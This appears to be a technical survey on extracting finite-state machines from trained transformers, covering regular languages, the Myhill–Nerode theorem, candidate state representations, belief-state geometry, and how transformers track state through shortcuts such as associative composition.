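# Extracting Finite-State Machines from Transformers

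## What are finite-state machines, regular languages and transformers?

A finite-state machine is a mathematical model of a computer with a fixed amount of memory. It reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only which of finitely many states it is in. In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, every position in the string has direct access to everything before it. Extracting a finite-state machine from a trained transformer means finding a small machine that gives the same answers. When this works, a person can draw the machine as a diagram on a page and check it, which isn't possible with the transformer's weights.

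Much of the research uses regular languages, which are sets of strings simple enough that the correct machine is known in advance. Researchers can therefore judge whether an extraction is good.

### Strings, languages and machines

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, often {0, 1}, and a string is a finite sequence of them. The empty string, ε, has no symbols. A prefix is the part of a string read so far, so the prefixes of 011 are ε, 0, 01 and 011. A language is any set of strings, finite or infinite. A recogniser is a device that accepts or rejects a string. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to any computational device, so it covers neural networks as well as automata.

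The recogniser that matters most here is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has five parts:

- a finite set of states, Q
- an alphabet, Σ
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and one symbol and returns the next state
- a start state, q₀
- a set F of accepting states

The function δ takes the current state and one symbol and returns the next state. Applying it repeatedly from the start state q₀ gives the generalised transition function δ̂, which takes only a whole prefix and returns the state the machine is in after reading it. In symbols, δ̂(ε) = q₀, and δ̂(ua) = δ(δ̂(u), a) for any prefix u and symbol a. The DFA accepts a string when δ̂ maps it to a state in F. Each function determines the other on the states the machine can reach, but they are different things to compute because their inputs differ.

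A language is regular if some DFA recognises it. Equivalently, one can build it from single symbols using union, concatenation and the star, which means "zero or more repetitions". The language (01)* therefore contains ε, 01, 0101, 010101 and so on. Its DFA has three states:

- **start**, which is also the only accepting state. A 0 leads to half, a 1 leads to dead.
- **half**, midway through a pair. A 1 leads back to start, a 0 leads to dead.
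- **dead**, where both symbols lead back to dead.

On 0101, the machine goes through the states start, half, start, half, start, and accepts. On 0110, it goes through start, half, start, dead, dead, and rejects. A dead state is one from which the machine can never accept, whatever symbols follow.

Some authors leave the dead state out of the drawing. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) draws this same machine with two states and an implicit "undefined" one, and Butoi and colleagues allow transitions to be missing. State counts from papers with different conventions may not be directly comparable.

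A Moore machine is like a DFA, but has an output function in place of the set F. This function gives each state a label from some finite set, and a DFA is the special case where the labels are "accept" and "reject".

### Equivalent prefixes

Two prefixes u and v are equivalent if, for every string w, uw and vw are either both in the language or both outside it. One continuation is enough to show that two prefixes are not equivalent. In (01)*, for example, the prefixes 0 and 1 are both outside the language, but adding a 1 gives 01, which is in the language, and 11, which is not. The prefixes 1 and 00 are equivalent because no continuation of either is in the language. Grouping equivalent strings together produces three classes: the strings of (01)*, those strings with one extra 0 at the end, and everything else.

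The number of classes and the number of states are both three because of a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. Under this theorem, a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes of equivalent prefixes, and the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest DFA. If two prefixes lead a DFA to the same state, it will accept both or reject both whatever symbols follow, so the prefixes are equivalent. Inequivalent prefixes therefore need different states, and no DFA can have fewer states than there are classes. A DFA needs no more states than that because the classes can themselves serve as states. If u and v are equivalent, then so are ua and va for any symbol a, so appending a takes all the prefixes in one class to the same next class.

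The smallest DFA for a regular language is also unique, apart from the names of its states, so extraction has a single right answer. The definition of equivalence involves only the language, not any machine.

The theorem also gives a quick way to show that a language is not regular. One example is the language of correctly balanced brackets with no limit on nesting. A string of n opening brackets becomes balanced if exactly n closing brackets follow it, but not if any other number does. So "(", "((", "(((" and so on are all in different classes, which means there are infinitely many classes and no DFA can recognize the language. The same reasoning applies to Moore machines, with "gets the same label" in place of "belongs to the language".

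### The test languages

Parity is the set of binary strings with an odd number of ones. Its DFA has two states and no dead state. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. Some papers, including *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020), define Parity with an even number of ones instead, which changes only which of the two states accepts.

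The Tomita grammars are seven small regular languages from 1982 that became the standard benchmark for extracting automata from neural networks. Their definitions vary slightly. For example, Merrill and Tsilivis use the letters a and b. The definitions below follow Bhattamishra and colleagues, and the state counts include any dead state.

| Tomita | Strings in the language | States in the smallest DFA | Star-free |
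|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1* | 2 | yes |
| 2 | (10)* | 3 | yes |
| 3 | every odd run of 1s has an even run of 0s (possibly none) after it | 5 | no |
| 4 | no three 0s in a row | 4 | yes |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | no |
| 6 | number of 1s minus number of 0s divisible by 3 | 3 | no |
| 7 | 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 5 | yes |

Tomita 2 is the running example with its symbols exchanged.

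Dyck languages consist of strings of correctly balanced brackets. They are regular only if nesting depth is limited. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that bounded nesting is the better model of human language, where clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

Papers number Dyck languages in different ways. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, number them by depth. Their D₁ is (01)\*, with 0 as the opening bracket and 1 as the closing one, and their D₂ is (0(01)\*1)\*, which allows two levels. In the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), Dyck-k has k types of bracket and unlimited depth, so Dyck-2 is not regular, although D₂ is. The usual notation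 for specifying both numbers is Dyck-(k, D), with k for bracket types and D for depth, but *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) writes Dyck-(2, k), where k is the depth. With one bracket type, the machine's state is just the current depth, so Dₙ needs n + 2 states, including the dead one. With two types, the machine has to keep the exact sequence of open brackets, and Dyck-(2, 3) already needs 16 states.

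Adriaensen and Maene use two more families. The First language contains the strings that begin with a 1. The Grid languages Gₙ describe a walk along a corridor of n squares, where the two symbols are steps left and right and a step into a wall leaves the position unchanged. Unlike the Dyck machines, a Grid machine has no dead state.

A language is star-free if one can build it with union, concatenation and complement ("all strings except these"), without the star. Some languages usually written with a star are still star-free. For example, (01)* is the set of strings that do not begin with 1, do not end with 0, and contain neither 00 nor 11, and each of those conditions needs only complement and concatenation. (The set of all strings is itself the complement of the empty set.) However, (00)* and Parity are not star-free, because both require counting modulo two. Dot-depth ranks star-free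 languages by how deeply their concatenations must nest, and Dₙ has dot-depth n. Researchers care about these distinctions because they bear on length generalisation, which is whether a network stays correct on strings longer than any it was trained on.

### What a transformer does with a string

A transformer turns a string into a sequence of vectors, one per position, and then updates those vectors layer by layer. This description follows Strobl and colleagues.

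The network first turns each symbol into a vector, called its embedding, and usually adds a second vector that encodes the symbol's position. The vectors then pass through layers that each have two parts.

The first part is attention, which moves information between positions. The network applies linear maps to the vector at each position to compute a query, a key and a value. For position i, the score of position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, scaled by a constant. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position i receives the weighted average of the values. Several of these computations, called "heads", run in parallel. In a transformer that predicts what comes next, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so position i receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

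The second part is a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector at a position rather than replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Layers also rescale vectors to control their size. After the last layer, a map called the unembedding converts each vector into scores for the possible outputs.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the string. Under a causal mask, the vector at position i depends only on the first i symbols, so each layer assigns each prefix one vector, called the prefix vector. Experimenters usually put a start marker in front of the string so that the empty string ε also gets a vector.

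A transformer with no start marker, and with the mask as its only source of order, cannot recognise a language as simple as (00)*. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved this by showing that on a string of identical symbols, every value vector is the same, so every weighted average of them is the same, and this holds through any number of layers.

The networks in these experiments are tiny. Adriaensen and Maene's have one layer, four heads and a residual stream of 16 numbers.

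### Recurrent networks came first

A recurrent neural network keeps a single hidden vector and updates it at each symbol using hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the vector for the current symbol and g is the same function at every step. In the simplest version, g multiplies each vector by a weight matrix, adds the results and applies tanh.

A recurrent neural network is already nearly a DFA: its weights define the one-step transition function, and it lacks only a finite set of states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes such a network as a deterministic, "though possibly infinite", state machine. Early extraction methods made the set of states finite by dividing the space of hidden vectors into cells. Omlin and Giles (1996) divided each coordinate into equal intervals and explored outwards from the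 network's initial vector. Each new cell became a state, and one sample vector per cell determined its transitions. Their networks had 8 hidden values, so two intervals per coordinate give 256 cells. With 100 hidden values the count is about 10³⁰, so others grouped the vectors by clustering, and Weiss and colleagues used L*, an algorithm that learns a DFA through queries. There was also a theoretical reason for optimism, because when the outputs of tanh are close to +1 or −1, as Merrill and Tsilivis note they tend to be in trained networks, only finitely many hidden vectors need to be distinguished. The connection between automata and neural networks dates back to the 1950s, when Kleene and Minsky formalised finite automata partly as models of neural networks.

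A transformer has no function g that computes the vector for a prefix from the previous prefix's final vector and one new symbol. Instead, each layer uses attention to draw on earlier positions. Adriaensen and Maene suggest comparing the whole forward pass with the generalised transition function δ̂ rather than with δ.

### Three ways to train on a regular language

Experimenters train networks on different tasks, of which Adriaensen and Maene distinguish three. In membership prediction, the network predicts whether the prefix is in the language. In state prediction, it predicts the state that the target DFA is in after reading the prefix. In next-symbol prediction, it predicts which symbols may come next and whether the string may end there. A symbol a may follow the prefix u if uav is in the language for some continuation v, and the string may end at u if u is in the language.

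The three tasks give these labels for (01)*. The three bits in the last column show whether 0 may follow, whether 1 may follow, and whether the string may end.

| State | Prefixes that reach it | Membership | State | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | ε, 01, 0101, … | accept | start | 1 0 1 |
| half | 0, 010, 01010, … | reject | half | 0 1 0 |
| dead | 1, 00, 011, … | reject | dead | 0 0 0 |

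All prefixes in a row get the same labels because they reach the same state and so have the same continuations. Each task therefore assigns labels to the DFA's states, which makes it a Moore machine. Other labelling schemes work the same way. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), the network labels each prefix of a bracket string as valid, as the beginning of a valid string, or as neither. On (01)*, those labels would correspond to the states start, half and dead, respectively.

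Next-symbol labels can distinguish states that membership labels do not, such as half and dead. They do not distinguish every pair of states, however. In D₃, depths one and two have the same next-symbol label, because at both depths either bracket may follow and the string may not end. In Parity, both symbols are always allowed, so next-symbol labels carry exactly as much information as accept or reject labels.

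Butoi and colleagues object to testing networks on proxy tasks instead of recognition, because most theorems about what transformers can compute are about recognisers. Next-symbol prediction is closer to recognition than this objection suggests, since its "may end" bit marks whether the prefix is in the language. The bigger difference is in the data. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained only on strings from the language, so no prefix in their training data reached a dead state. Ordinary language modelling is even further from recognition, because the network outputs probabilities and someone has to choose a cut-off. Yao and colleagues define a model as generating a language if, for some threshold above zero, the language consists of exactly those strings in which every symbol gets at least that probability.

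In all of these set-ups, the language that the trained network accepts or generates (the learnt language) may differ from the one that supplied the labels (the target language). Richer labels do not guarantee that the two will match. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn DFAs in general, even from next-symbol labels. The proof constructs languages in which nearly all the extra labels are uninformative, much as they are in Parity.

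## What can count as the state in a transformer?

Nobody builds a state into a transformer, so anyone who wants to extract a machine from one must first decide which of its internal quantities to treat as the state. It helps to begin with what a finite machine requires. By the reasoning behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite machine can give every prefix its label exactly when one can sort the prefixes into finitely many classes such that

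- all prefixes in a class have the same label, and
- the class of a prefix u and the next symbol a together fix the class of ua.

The classes are then the states, and the map from prefixes to classes is the generalised transition function δ̂.

These requirements constrain which prefixes end up together. They say nothing about how the network gets there, so a transformer that processes all the symbols at once can satisfy them as well as a network that steps through the string. (How it can reach the right class without stepping is the subject of the next section.)

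In (01)\*, the prefixes ε, 01 and 0101 all reach the state start. Consider one attention layer that weights all positions equally, has a start marker and has no information about position. If the value vectors of the marker, 0 and 1 are s, z and o, the layer computes these averages at the last position:

- ε gives s
- 01 gives (s + z + o)/3
- 0101 gives (s + 2z + 2o)/5

These three vectors generally differ, and they approach (z + o)/2 as the string gets longer. A state can have several vectors if some rule can sort them all into the same class, but no rule can separate two states that share a vector. The prefixes 0011 and 0101 have the same number of 0s and 1s and the same last symbol, so a single layer without positions gives both the same vector, whatever its weights. But 0101 is in the language and 0011 leads to the dead state, so this layer cannot recognise (01)\*.

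### The vector just before the unembedding

Adriaensen and Maene compare the forward pass with δ̂, taking the last layer's prefix vector, just before the unembedding, as the forward pass's value. One affine map and a softmax then turn this vector into the network's output. This step corresponds to the output function of a Moore machine. The hidden vector and the output are related in the same way in the recurrent networks that Weiss and colleagues studied.

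The analogy with recurrent networks is imperfect, though. If two prefixes give a recurrent network the same hidden vector, it will treat them alike from then on, because its later computation depends only on that vector and the symbols that follow. A transformer doesn't use its last-layer vector again after computing the output. When the next symbol arrives, it attends to the keys and values of earlier positions, which are computed from the inputs to each layer. Two prefixes with the same last-layer vector therefore get the same label, but can still get different labels after further symbols are added. Training on membership doesn't require this vector to distinguish half from dead, since both are labelled "reject". Training on state prediction removes the problem, and Adriaensen and Maene used that task to check whether their extracted machines were faithful.

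In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) work with encoders of the BERT family. These encoders put a special marker, [CLS], in front of the string. Zhang and colleagues use the marker's vector after the last layer, which serves as a summary of the whole string, as the state. Because the encoders have no causal mask, adding one symbol can change the vectors at every position. Each prefix therefore needs its own forward pass, and tracing the states along a string of n symbols takes n + 1 passes.

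Under a causal mask, adding a symbol leaves the vectors at earlier positions unchanged, as Pakniyat (2026) proves layer by layer in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*. One pass over a string therefore gives the vectors for all its prefixes.

### The cache of keys and values

Because the earlier vectors do not change, a causal transformer can store their keys and values and add only those of the new symbol. Engineers use this store, called the key-value cache, to save time, but unlike the prefix vector, it also has a one-step update. Pakniyat writes the update as Xₙ₊₁ = φ(Xₙ, w), where Xₙ is the cache after n symbols and w is the new symbol, and proves that it gives the same outputs as rereading the whole string.

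Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, describe this in terms of recurrent networks. Their hidden state is a matrix with g(t) rows after t symbols, where g(t) = 1 gives an ordinary recurrent network and g(t) = t gives a transformer. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) likewise treats the cache as the memory and the last layer's vector as a summary of only the current step.

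The cache itself cannot be the state of a finite machine. It gains a row with every symbol, so prefixes of different lengths never have the same cache. In Adriaensen and Maene's network, each symbol adds 16 numbers of keys and 16 of values. After a start marker and 100 symbols, the cache holds 3,232 numbers, while the machine for (01)\* has only three states.

A limit on input length makes the number of states finite. Pakniyat points out that a model with a maximum context length that always chooses its most probable next symbol is a finite-state machine and must eventually repeat itself. The states in that argument are the possible contexts. With two symbols and a limit of 100, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ of them, which is too many to draw in a diagram, so a useful extraction has to merge prefixes.

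Some evidence suggests that much of the cache is dispensable. Oren and colleagues capped its size and, at each step beyond the cap, dropped the position with the lowest attention score. Three language models of about 7 billion parameters predicted the text of full-length books nearly as well with 512 positions as with 4,096. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by at most 0.4 points. Answering questions about research papers required half the full cache. But a capped cache still holds vectors of real numbers, so this is far from finding a small set of states.

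### Belief states

Some strings come from a random source rather than a DFA. A common model of such a source is the hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best summary of a prefix is a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the source's three hidden states probability 1/3. If the first symbol the observer sees is a 1, it is twice as likely to have come from the state that always emits 1 as from the random state. The source has since moved to its next state, so the observer now gives probability 2/3 to the random state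 and 1/3 to the state that always emits 0. If another 1 follows, the source must have been in the random state, so the observer knows that the next symbol will be a 0. Working through every case gives seven possible beliefs, although the source has only three states.

In general, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry (i, j) is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The belief η, written as a row vector, changes on seeing x to

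η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the probabilities sum to one. The old belief and the new symbol fix the new belief, as a finite machine requires. But there may be infinitely many beliefs. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on one such source, called Mess3, which has three hidden states and whose beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. An affine map from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream to the beliefs reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle.

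Their other source has 36 beliefs, many of which predict the same next symbol. The final layer's vectors did not contain the full set of beliefs, but the vectors from all the layers joined together did. As with half and dead above, the last layer can drop any distinction that is not needed for the current output, which is a reason to search the earlier layers for states too.

Later work looks for the same structure in less artificial settings. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for it in large language models. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a linear map can recover beliefs from a model trained on natural-looking text with a planted hidden variable, though the recovered beliefs are noisier than an ideal observer's.

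Belief states generalise the states of a DFA. If the source moves deterministically from a known start, the belief always assigns probability 1 to a single state, which is δ̂ of the prefix. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) adds that, unless the description of the source is redundant, the beliefs match the states of the smallest machine that predicts the source. Two prefixes share a state in that machine when each continuation has the same probability after either prefix, which is the probabilistic version of equivalence.

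### Are transformers stateless?

Zhang and colleagues describe transformers as inherently stateless. They argue that a transformer processes the symbols together, so nothing in it corresponds to a transition when one more symbol arrives. They also argue that positional embeddings make it non-deterministic, because the same symbol starts with a different vector at each position. They therefore train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extract a DFA from that network.

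A trained transformer computes the same vector each time it processes the same string, so "non-deterministic" is the wrong word for it. It has no one-step rule for updating the prefix vector, but this doesn't rule out a finite machine, since the classes can ignore position.

Adriaensen and Maene reply that a transformer that recognises a regular language must simulate a state, and that it can do so by computing δ̂. The first claim follows from the definition of equivalence. If u and v are not equivalent, a correct recogniser must answer differently on uw and vw for some continuation w, so its behaviour must distinguish u from v.

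This reply is right, but it doesn't locate the distinction within the network. In a causal transformer, the distinction must be somewhere in the cache, because the cache and w together determine the answer. This is a weak constraint, since the cache usually differs between any two strings. An encoder without a causal mask processes u again when it reads uw, so the [CLS] vector for u alone need not record anything beyond accept or reject. The reply also applies only to a correct recogniser. If a transformer has failed to learn its target language, a small machine may not describe what it learnt instead.

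Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that a transformer passes no fixed-size state from one symbol to the next, but there may still be a finite-state machine to extract.

### Machines that never return to a state

A result from October 2026 covers transformers whether or not they learnt their target. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove that a transformer behaves exactly like a finite machine under these conditions:

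- Every number belongs to one finite set, which is the same for all string lengths, and every operation rounds its result to a member of that set.
- There are no positional encodings and no layer normalisation.
- Attention uses softmax with a strict causal mask, under which a position sees earlier positions but not itself. The first position sees nothing and gets a zero vector from attention.
- Sums within attention depend on which terms occur and how often, but not on their order, and zero terms make no difference. A sum of non-negative terms is non-negative, and it becomes infinite once it contains more than some fixed number of copies of a positive value.
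- If the denominator of the softmax is zero or infinite, the attention head outputs zero.

The machine is a Mealy machine, whose output depends on the current symbol as well as the state. It emits the transformer's exact output vector at every position. The smallest such machine is unique apart from the names of its states. In it, two prefixes lead to the same state when the transformer gives the same outputs on every continuation of them. This is the Myhill–Nerode construction applied to the transformer's behaviour instead of the target language.

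The machine is also partially ordered, which means that it can stay in a state but never returns to one it has left. Because sums overflow, an attention head can count the earlier positions with a given key and value only up to some threshold. The cached keys and values of earlier positions never change, so a fact such as "at least three earlier positions had this key and value" stays true once it becomes true. Finitely many facts of this kind, together with the current symbol, determine the output. The set of facts that hold so far can therefore serve as the state, and because this set can only grow, the machine cannot return to an earlier state after leaving it.

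Such a machine cannot recognize Parity. A long enough run of 1s brings it to a state that loops on 1, so every further 1 gets the same output, but the correct answer alternates. It cannot recognize (01)\* either. For large n, (01)ⁿ brings the machine to a state that loops on both symbols, so (01)ⁿ0 ends in the same state. Adding a 1 to each string gives (01)ⁿ1, which should be rejected, and (01)ⁿ01, which should be accepted, but the machine gives the same answer for both. Similar arguments rule out Tomita 2 to 6, leaving only Tomita 1 and 7.

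A cycle in the DFA is not always a problem, because a Mealy machine's output can depend on the current symbol. In the corridor with two squares, G₂, the walker's position after any step depends only on the direction of that step. The DFA moves back and forth between two states, but a Mealy machine with one state gives the right label at every step.

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, had already proved a closely related result: transformers that give their answer at an end marker recognise exactly the languages whose smallest DFA is partially ordered. They also trained such transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The best runs reached 100% accuracy on all five partially ordered languages, 87.7% on (01)\* and 52.1% on Parity. In a separate language-modelling experiment, a linear classifier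 could separate the transformer's vectors by DFA state for two partially ordered languages, but the vectors of different states were mixed together for a language whose DFA has a cycle.

Neither result guarantees a small machine. For a network with the same dimensions as Adriaensen and Maene's, using 32-bit numbers, Henry and colleagues' upper bound on the number of state changes along one string exceeds 10⁴⁹.

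The ban on positional information also matters. Henry and colleagues show that heads limited to a window of recent positions give a larger class of machines, in which a partially ordered machine can also read a fixed number of recent symbols. That is enough for (01)\*, where the next state depends only on the current symbol, the last symbol and whether an error has occurred. It is not enough for Parity, because the recent symbols are always the same in a long run of 1s, or for D₂ (brackets nested up to two deep), because the current depth can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back.

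Adriaensen and Maene's networks used rotary encodings, which build relative position into attention. According to Henry and colleagues, these encodings in practice act like a look-back over a fixed distance. On test strings of 100 symbols, the networks were correct up to an average length of 88 for (01)\*, 45 for D₂ and 17 for Parity. This order fits the theory, but there were only three networks per language. Henry and colleagues also cite experiments in which transformers generalise to longer strings on bounded Dyck languages, which requires numerical precision that grows with string length.

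## How does a transformer reach the right state without stepping through the string?

A DFA reads 100 symbols in 100 steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer could copy this procedure with 100 layers, one per transition, but real transformers have far fewer layers than their inputs have symbols. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a "shortcut" as any solution that gives the right state after every prefix and whose depth grows more slowly than the string's length.

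### Composing functions in pairs

For a fixed symbol, the transition function δ becomes a function from states to states. In (01)\*, the symbol 0 sends start to half and every other state to dead, while 1 sends half to start and every other state to dead. The function for a block of symbols is the composition of its symbols' functions. For example, the block 01 sends start back to start and the other two states to dead. Blocks of any length give only six different functions for this language, including the one for the empty block, which leaves every state unchanged.

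Composition is associative, so the grouping doesn't matter. A network can compose the functions of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then compose the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. For T symbols, this takes about log₂ T rounds. The network uses the start state only at the end, as the input to the resulting function.

In Parity, a 1 flips the state (F) and a 0 keeps it (K). Two flips make a keep. Since a causal transformer has to give an answer at every position, each position builds up its own block, which doubles in length with each layer and ends at that position:

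| String | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol alone | F | K | F | F | K | F | F | K |
| Layer 1: last two symbols | F | F | F | K | F | F | K | F |
| Layer 2: last four | F | F | K | F | K | F | F | K |
| Layer 3: last eight | F | F | K | F | F | K | F | F |

In layer 3, the last position combines its own K, which covers symbols five to eight, with the F from four positions back, which covers symbols one to four. The result is F, so the string has an odd number of ones and is in the language. Attention fetches the earlier block, and the feed-forward network looks up the composition.

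Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite machine, with depth proportional to log T and a maximum width that grows with the square of the number of states. By the table's count, 100 symbols need seven layers. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, show that the tree still works with ordinary softmax attention and coarse rounding, provided that width also grows with log T. They add that such results overestimate what transformers learn on automata.

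### Machines that need no extra depth

Parity has an even shorter solution, which takes one layer at any length. One attention head can weight all positions equally to get the proportion of ones (5/8 in the example), and combining this with the position gives the count. The feed-forward network then only has to compute whether the count, here 5, is odd. However, it needs a separate piece for each possible count, so its width grows with T.

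A theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 shows how far this extends. Every finite machine breaks up into a cascade of simple ones, each of which reads the input symbol and the states of the machines before it. Some of the simple machines are memory cells, which hold a value until a new one overwrites it. The others only permute their states. If all the permuting machines are counters modulo a prime number, the original machine is called solvable.

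One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a token on a ring, controlled by two symbols, "advance" and "reverse". The state is the token's position and direction, and two counters can compute it without stepping through the string. The first computes the direction at every point, which depends only on whether the number of reversals so far is even or odd. The second adds up the advances, each as +1 or −1 according to the direction at that moment, and reduces the total modulo the size of the ring to get the position.

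Attention handles both kinds of part easily, by finding the most recent write to a memory cell and by adding up the inputs to a counter. Liu and colleagues therefore prove that a transformer can simulate any solvable machine with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on T. However, their general bound on the width is doubly exponential in the number of states.

The standard unsolvable example is S₅, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Each symbol is a reordering, and the state is the combined effect of the reorderings so far. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer of fixed depth, with width polynomial in T and numbers of on the order of log T bits, cannot track such a machine on long strings unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Most researchers believe they are different. None of the test languages in the first section has this obstacle.

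*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) studies idealised transformers whose attention splits its weight equally among the top-scoring positions. With log T bits of precision and under the same assumption about circuits, these transformers recognise exactly the solvable regular languages. The paper compares the levels of difficulty to assignments in a program: `x = 4` needs a memory cell, `x = x + 5` needs a counter, and swapping `x` with `y` can need an unsolvable machine. The growing precision is essential, because arithmetic with a fixed number of bits limits transformers to the partially ordered machines of the previous section, which cannot recognise Parity.

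Some machines have better shortcuts than the general theorem gives. Liu and colleagues need only two layers to track a walk along a corridor of any length, although this version relies on a max-pooling operation that standard transformers lack. The first layer keeps a running total of steps right minus steps left, as if there were no walls. The second finds the last moment when the walker stood at an end of the corridor. Suppose the squares are numbered 0 to 3 and the walker starts at 0, goes right four times, then left once. The running total is 3, but the walker was last at a wall after the fourth step, on square 3, and has moved one step left since, to square 2.

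### What training finds

All these networks are built by hand. To test what training produces, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines. Given a random string of 100 symbols, a network had to output the machine's state after every prefix. The networks could not have memorised the answers, because each was trained on at most a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible strings. For every machine, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy at some depth.

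| Machine | States | Solvable | Fewest layers for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of 4 squares | 4 | yes | 1 |
| Corridor of 9 squares | 9 | yes | 2 |
| Ring of 4 positions with reversals | 8 | yes | 3 |
| Even reorderings of 4 objects (A₄) | 12 | yes | 10 |
| All reorderings of 4 objects (S₄) | 24 | yes | 13 |
| Even reorderings of 5 objects (A₅) | 60 | no | 7 |
| All reorderings of 5 objects (S₅) | 120 | no | 13 |

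These depths are well below 100, so the networks did find shortcuts, but we can't tell which ones from the depths alone. The unsolvable group A₅ needed fewer layers than the solvable group A₄. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the labels of larger machines carry more information. At this length the tree needs only about seven layers, so the experiment can't distinguish depth that grows with log T from constant depth.

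Training was also unreliable. With two layers, the best Parity run reached 99.8% and the median run 83.0%. On the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, directly trained transformers failed on the unsolvable class even at training lengths. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' figures less than it seems to, because those figures are for the best of 20 runs.

Two results give better clues to the mechanism. In a four-layer network trained on the nine-square corridor, some heads in the last layer put their attention weight on the positions where the walker was at a wall and none on anything earlier, much as in the hand-built version. Networks trained on Parity also seem to count the ones. Liu and colleagues trained them on 40-symbol strings in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested them on strings of the same length with different proportions of 0 and 1. Accuracy fell, most of all on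 strings whose number of ones had been rare in training. A network using the tree would compose flips and keeps without computing that total, so it would have no obvious reason to fail on those strings. Still, Liu and colleagues do not claim that trained networks match their constructions, and they could interpret only a few simple models.

### Two ways to track permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside networks trained on S₅ and on S₃, the six reorderings of three objects. They mostly fine-tuned Pythia, a pretrained language model with 160 million parameters, to give the current order of the objects after each of 100 reorderings. Across models, they found two mechanisms:

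- **The associative algorithm** is the tree described above, in which each layer doubles the length of the composed blocks.
- **The parity-associative algorithm** first works out whether the reorderings so far amount to an even or odd number of swaps. This needs only a count, and it rules out half the possible states. The network then finds the rest of the answer by composing blocks.

Prefix patching is one test that separates them. The researchers change the first reordering in a string, which changes the final answer. They then run the network on the changed string but, at one layer, overwrite the vectors of the first t positions with those from the original run. If the original answer comes back, those positions at that layer carried the information about the first reordering. In the associative algorithm, this information spreads over blocks that double in length, so the prefix that must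 be restored roughly doubles with each layer. Step-by-step processing would lengthen it by one position per layer. Some networks showed the doubling pattern throughout, while others had a middle region where patching restored part of the answer but left the wrong parity.

The other evidence was consistent with this division. In the parity-associative networks, a linear classifier could read parity from early layers, and some early heads attended specifically to the odd reorderings. These networks learned parity before the full state, and their parity stayed correct on longer strings than their full answers did. In the associative networks, parity and state improved together during training and failed at the same string length, and a linear classifier could read parity only at the last layer or not at all.

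S₃ is equivalent to the ring with three positions and is solvable, so a fixed number of layers would be enough. Yet Li and colleagues found no network that used a fully parallel method, and none that processed the string step by step. The existence of a shallower solution therefore doesn't reliably predict what training will produce. The order of the training data alone could determine which of the two mechanisms a network learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly, while Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if not.

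Li and colleagues caution that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient, so a network that shows them might not be using the algorithm. The evidence against step-by-step processing is stronger than the evidence for the tree. The evidence is least specific about how the parity-associative networks compose what is left after parity, a step that seems brittle and variable between runs.

### One layer and a few decisive symbols

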